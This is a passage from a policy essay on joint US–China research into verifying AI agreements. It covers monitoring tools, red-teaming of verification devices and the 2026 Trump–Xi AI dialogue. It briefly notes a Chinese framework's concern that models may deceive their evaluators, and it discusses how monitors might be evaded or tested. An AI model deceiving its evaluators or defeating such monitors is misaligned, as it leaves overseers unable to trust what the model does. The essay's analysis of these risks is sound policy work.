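Even so, the leading state has some reason to fund the research before deciding whether it wants limits, because it may lose its lead or conclude that its own systems are too dangerous to develop at full speed. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of one day making an agreement possible. The programme is worth funding if that agreement would be worth more than $2 billion, which is small compared with the cost of a war or a serious AI disaster. This calculation leaves out any secrets the research gives away, which is a reason to start with the least sensitive methods.

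Political conditions can also change faster than technical ones. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarised by New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues that the uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can make arms control possible. Researchers can have verification tools ready for such an opening, whenever it comes.

### Research in place of commitments

Governments could also use joint research to look cooperative while promising nothing. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports critics' view that Beijing will treat AI talks as a performance and use them to complain about export controls. It concedes they may be right, noting that the 2024 Geneva talks achieved little and that China sent diplomats instead of technical experts. An American government that did not want limits could use research the same way by always asking for one more study.

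China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* finds that research cooperation between the two countries has grown, even though their governments do not coordinate on regulation or enforcement. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, but the American and Chinese governments did not hold their first dedicated talks on AI until 2024.

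Officials can also become protective of a joint project. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is so anxious to preserve negotiations that it hesitates to act when the other side cheats. If A and B ran a successful joint laboratory, A's officials might play down a suspicious finding to avoid losing the laboratory. Keeping the researchers separate from the people who judge compliance would help, though a serious accusation would probably end the joint work anyway.

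One objection is that research can replace a commitment only if one is on offer, and the American and Chinese governments are barely talking. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, after a two-year gap that *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls remarkable. Some supporters of the dialogue do not want it to lead to an arms-control deal. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) would limit it to a modest exchange of technical practices. Still, American and Chinese researchers have begun to write about verification together, for instance in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

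Research also produces results that outsiders can judge, whereas a diplomatic statement may not commit anyone to anything. For example, outsiders can check whether a network tap records the right traffic. To make stalling harder, A and B could say in advance how accurate a tool must be before they will try it in a real data centre. If a tool met that standard, a government that refused the trial would at least have to explain why.

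### AI changes faster than treaties

Arms control is slow. The treaty entered into force about 28 months after the joint experiment in Nevada, even though the two governments had already agreed on the limit. If AI methods become three times as efficient every year, the same chips could do 13 times as much after 28 months. A compute threshold sensible at the start would then be far too high, and a verification tool might no longer suit the way developers train models.

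A and B can deal with part of this by agreeing once on how to count computation and letting a joint commission revise the limit. The members of the Open Skies Treaty did something similar when they approved digital cameras to replace film. Harack and colleagues also expect monitoring chips to remain useful even if training methods change, because every method has to run on hardware.

Some tools will go out of date much faster than others. A commitment to a file works the same way whatever the file contains, and a network tap needs changing mainly when the network changes. A power classifier needs new recordings for new chips and new kinds of model, and a test for dangerous abilities may be obsolete within months. A and B would have to keep researching the last two methods for as long as the agreement lasted.

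## How joint research could be run, and how far it has come

Chinese and Western researchers have started to work out how joint verification research might proceed. In a paper that the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues examine how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss three approaches to checking a claim, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and how to develop the tools so that both sides trust them. They caution that some mechanisms are much more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing, as well as talks with officials and companies.

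A and B could agree on a claim, build tools to check it, publish the designs, try to break each other's tools, and then test the tools at a real site.

### Choosing the first claim

The first claim has to be precise enough to check. Amodo's examples are that certain chips run only inference, that the model on certain chips has passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data.

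For the second claim, an oversight-based check would presumably rely on people, such as inspectors who watch B's staff load the tested model. A proof-based check could use a cryptographic proof like FlashProve, and an infrastructure-based check could use network taps in the data centre. Shih and colleagues call the approaches complementary, which makes sense here because an inspector can confirm which machines the taps cover, and the taps keep working after the inspector leaves.

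The choice of claim matters because some tools can check several rules and others only one. Amodo says the builders need companies and governments to tell them which claims have the highest priority. The second claim looks like a good place to start, because reruns of sampled replies already work on small models. A and B could also run the first trials on an openly released model, so neither would put secret weights at risk.

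### Building and publishing the tools

The two states could build one device together, or each could build its own. *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post, argues that each state would trust its domestic chips but probably not a shared design, and that both could accept physical inspections.

This favours writing the specification together and manufacturing the devices separately. As in the gateway design, both devices could compute commitments to the same traffic. If the commitments differed, one device would be faulty or rigged, and the engineers would know which packets to examine. But two devices cost more than one, and a mistake in the shared specification would affect both.

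Publishing the specification makes it more likely that someone finds such a mistake. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that research on verification could also guide evaders. In a joint programme, however, B's engineers already know the design, so secrecy would mainly keep out independent researchers. A and B could publish the designs but hold back the details of a new weakness until they have a fix, as software companies usually do. If nobody can fix it, both governments need to know before they rely on the device.

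### Trying to break them

A team from each state should then attack the devices, including those its own side built. The startup Lucid Computing already has a similar arrangement for its own experiments. A government-funded red team (a group that plays the attacker) has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Control of the plan matters because a builder can easily choose tests that its device will pass.

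Tools that survive could then be tested in a working data centre, where the attackers could stage violations at random times without warning the people who run the monitor. If the monitor catches all of the first 60, A can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of violations of that kind. False alarms take longer to measure. To be equally confident that a site averages no more than one a year, A and B need about three years without any at one site, or three months without any at twelve. So they should start running monitors at many sites well before an agreement depends on them.

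Export controls could provide some of this experience. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checking where exported chips are and who uses them would be immediately useful to the United States and would test methods for later AI agreements. That seems right as far as the engineering goes, but the United States would be using these checks against China, which might then be less willing to accept the same devices under an agreement.

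### Who is building prototypes

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the builders as a small group of engineers. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is working on a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, the method for checking whether a reply came from the declared model. The pilot runs on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo is also working on power analysis and ways to wipe a chip's memory. Lucid's testbed consists of racks of H100 servers in a research cluster.

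Both descriptions come from the systems' builders, and neither includes results, an exact chip count, a budget or a date when the systems could be used in an agreement. Lucid's red team is the closest to an independent test, and its published findings will be better evidence than either company's account of its own work.

Most other results in the field also come from the people who designed the method. Independent tests matter. When Kimpson rebuilt one version of Gargiulo and Kulp's power classifier, the rebuilt version failed on honest work.

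The field is growing, judging by workshop attendance. About 40 people attended a workshop that Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, called the first of its kind on AI treaty verification. The Future of Life Institute initiated it, and the participants included staff from TamperSec, where Jonathan Happel works on tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the workshop that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held on 17 May 2026, though its subject was broader than treaties.

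### Money and time

Nobody has published a total for spending on verification research, but public budgets for testing AI give some idea of the scale. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* puts the yearly budget of the main American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, at $15 million, and that of the UK AI Security Institute at almost $90 million. At $30,000 a chip, the trusted cluster of 400 chips described earlier would cost $12 million, not including a secure room to house it. The chips alone would take up most of the American centre's budget for a year.

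The time estimates from Harack and colleagues and from Ansari, given earlier, range from several months for monitors outside the chip to eight years for new features inside chips to become widespread. Baker and colleagues list open research problems and do not think states can verify compliance confidently until there is significant progress on them.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that partial reruns of declared work were one to five years away. Two years later, Amodo has a pilot on one rack, so the earliest date has passed, but the rest of the range still looks plausible. Estimates that assume a serious effort are little help in predicting a completion date until someone funds that effort.

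### The September agreement

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September, after meeting Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had been established. The United States had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

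The presidents met in Washington a few days later. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's account, in which the two leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The White House described the outcome in similar terms, but called the technology "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that wording.

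Much about the channel remains unclear. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end. A harder problem, raised by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, is how a government could show that it was not attacking deliberately if AI agents from its country got into the other's infrastructure.

Verification tools could help with that. If B's data centre had a gateway that made commitments to its traffic, B could let a trusted cluster check which model had sent the messages and what instructions it had received. The logs might still not show whether B had intended the attack, but A would not have to rely on B's word alone.

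The two governments may also lack information to send. Delo points out that no American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share oversight, and some lack technical staff. Many of the best-qualified experts work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models.

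### Bessent's remarks and the Shenzhen meeting

In prepared remarks on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He confirmed the plan for a direct channel for serious incidents and warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. VOA noted that he did not say whether the channel was operating.

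Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the last day of the two-day Asia-Pacific summit. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). They also agreed to draw up an action plan, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes it as covering the whole relationship, not AI in particular.

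Back in Washington the next day, Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the same press conference he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If that became a rule, American chips would be easier to count, but a shared facility in a neutral country might need an exception.

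On 20 November, Bessent also told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work, which leaves open how anyone would monitor it.

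None of the outcomes reported from September or November includes verification. The military understanding would also be very hard to verify. Software that selects targets may run on a single small chip in a vehicle, so counting large clusters and measuring their power would reveal almost nothing. Even a complete record of the operation might show only that an officer pressed a button, not whether the officer had time to think about it.

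The exchange on testing is a more promising route. If two governments want to compare test results, each will eventually ask whether the other tested the same model it released, which is the second of Amodo's claims. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and one of these subgroups could take up the question. The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

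### Why each government resists slowing down

The American objection is mainly about losing the lead. Bessent said in June that the country's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump says "Whoever wins SI wins" in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), and he opposes any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology.

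China says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. It also opposed the US Commerce Department's rules of 16 November, which restricted remote access to advanced chips three days before the presidents met.

Verification would help with Vice President Vance's worry that China might not pause, but it would not remove either of these objections. The two governments would have to negotiate the terms of a limit as well as how to check it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

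### Contacts between experts

Unofficial contacts have gone further than official ones on this subject. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. At their meeting in Venice in September 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University called on governments and philanthropists to fund independent research into ways for states to verify safety claims made by developers and other states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief has since given officials an independent account of what such research can offer.

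Such meetings sometimes lead to official ones. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits talks of this kind with preparing the ground for the governments' Geneva meeting in May 2024. That meeting came about five years after the dialogue began, so experts who want governments to test equipment together may also have to wait years.

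Chinese institutions have also argued for verification. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by the same Tsinghua centre, calls for rigorous tests before release and says that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong adds that cryptography can prove facts to an outsider without revealing a model's weights or data. Western researchers are pursuing largely the same ideas, which makes a shared specification easier to imagine. But Dong describes no equipment, and there is little public sign of a Chinese counterpart to the prototypes from Amodo and Lucid. DeepSeek's deterministic training software is useful for reruns, though the company may well have built it for its own engineers.

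### What the laboratories have promised

In the letter "Pacing the Frontier" of 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo presents its own work as an answer to that request, so it has an interest in the government agreeing. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress replied to the letter with their recommendations in Noahpinion. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh the downsides, but they think pacing is impossible without preparation.

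In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory. *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, an Indian Express interview with the technology analyst Poe Zhao, explains that such an evaluator would have an employee's access while a model is still in development and could test whether it had crossed agreed danger thresholds. Zhao says that Chinese regulators can inspect training data, algorithms and risks before launch, but current rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. A Chinese safety framework recommends that developers validate safety during training and identifies the risk that models may deceive their evaluators, but it is guidance, not law.

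An embedded evaluator could learn things that no network tap would show, such as what the developers think their model can do. But when an American company admits an evaluator to its offices, China gets no evidence it can check. Neither country would be likely to let the other's evaluators have an employee's access to its AI companies, such as DeepSeek in China or Anthropic in the United States. The experiment could still show how much access an evaluator needs to reach a sound judgement, and perhaps how much of the evaluator's work a testing program could do instead.

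Even companies in the same country find this kind of access difficult to arrange. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's models. They had managed a similar exchange in 2025. Those tests involved publicly available models, whereas A and B would need to test unreleased ones.
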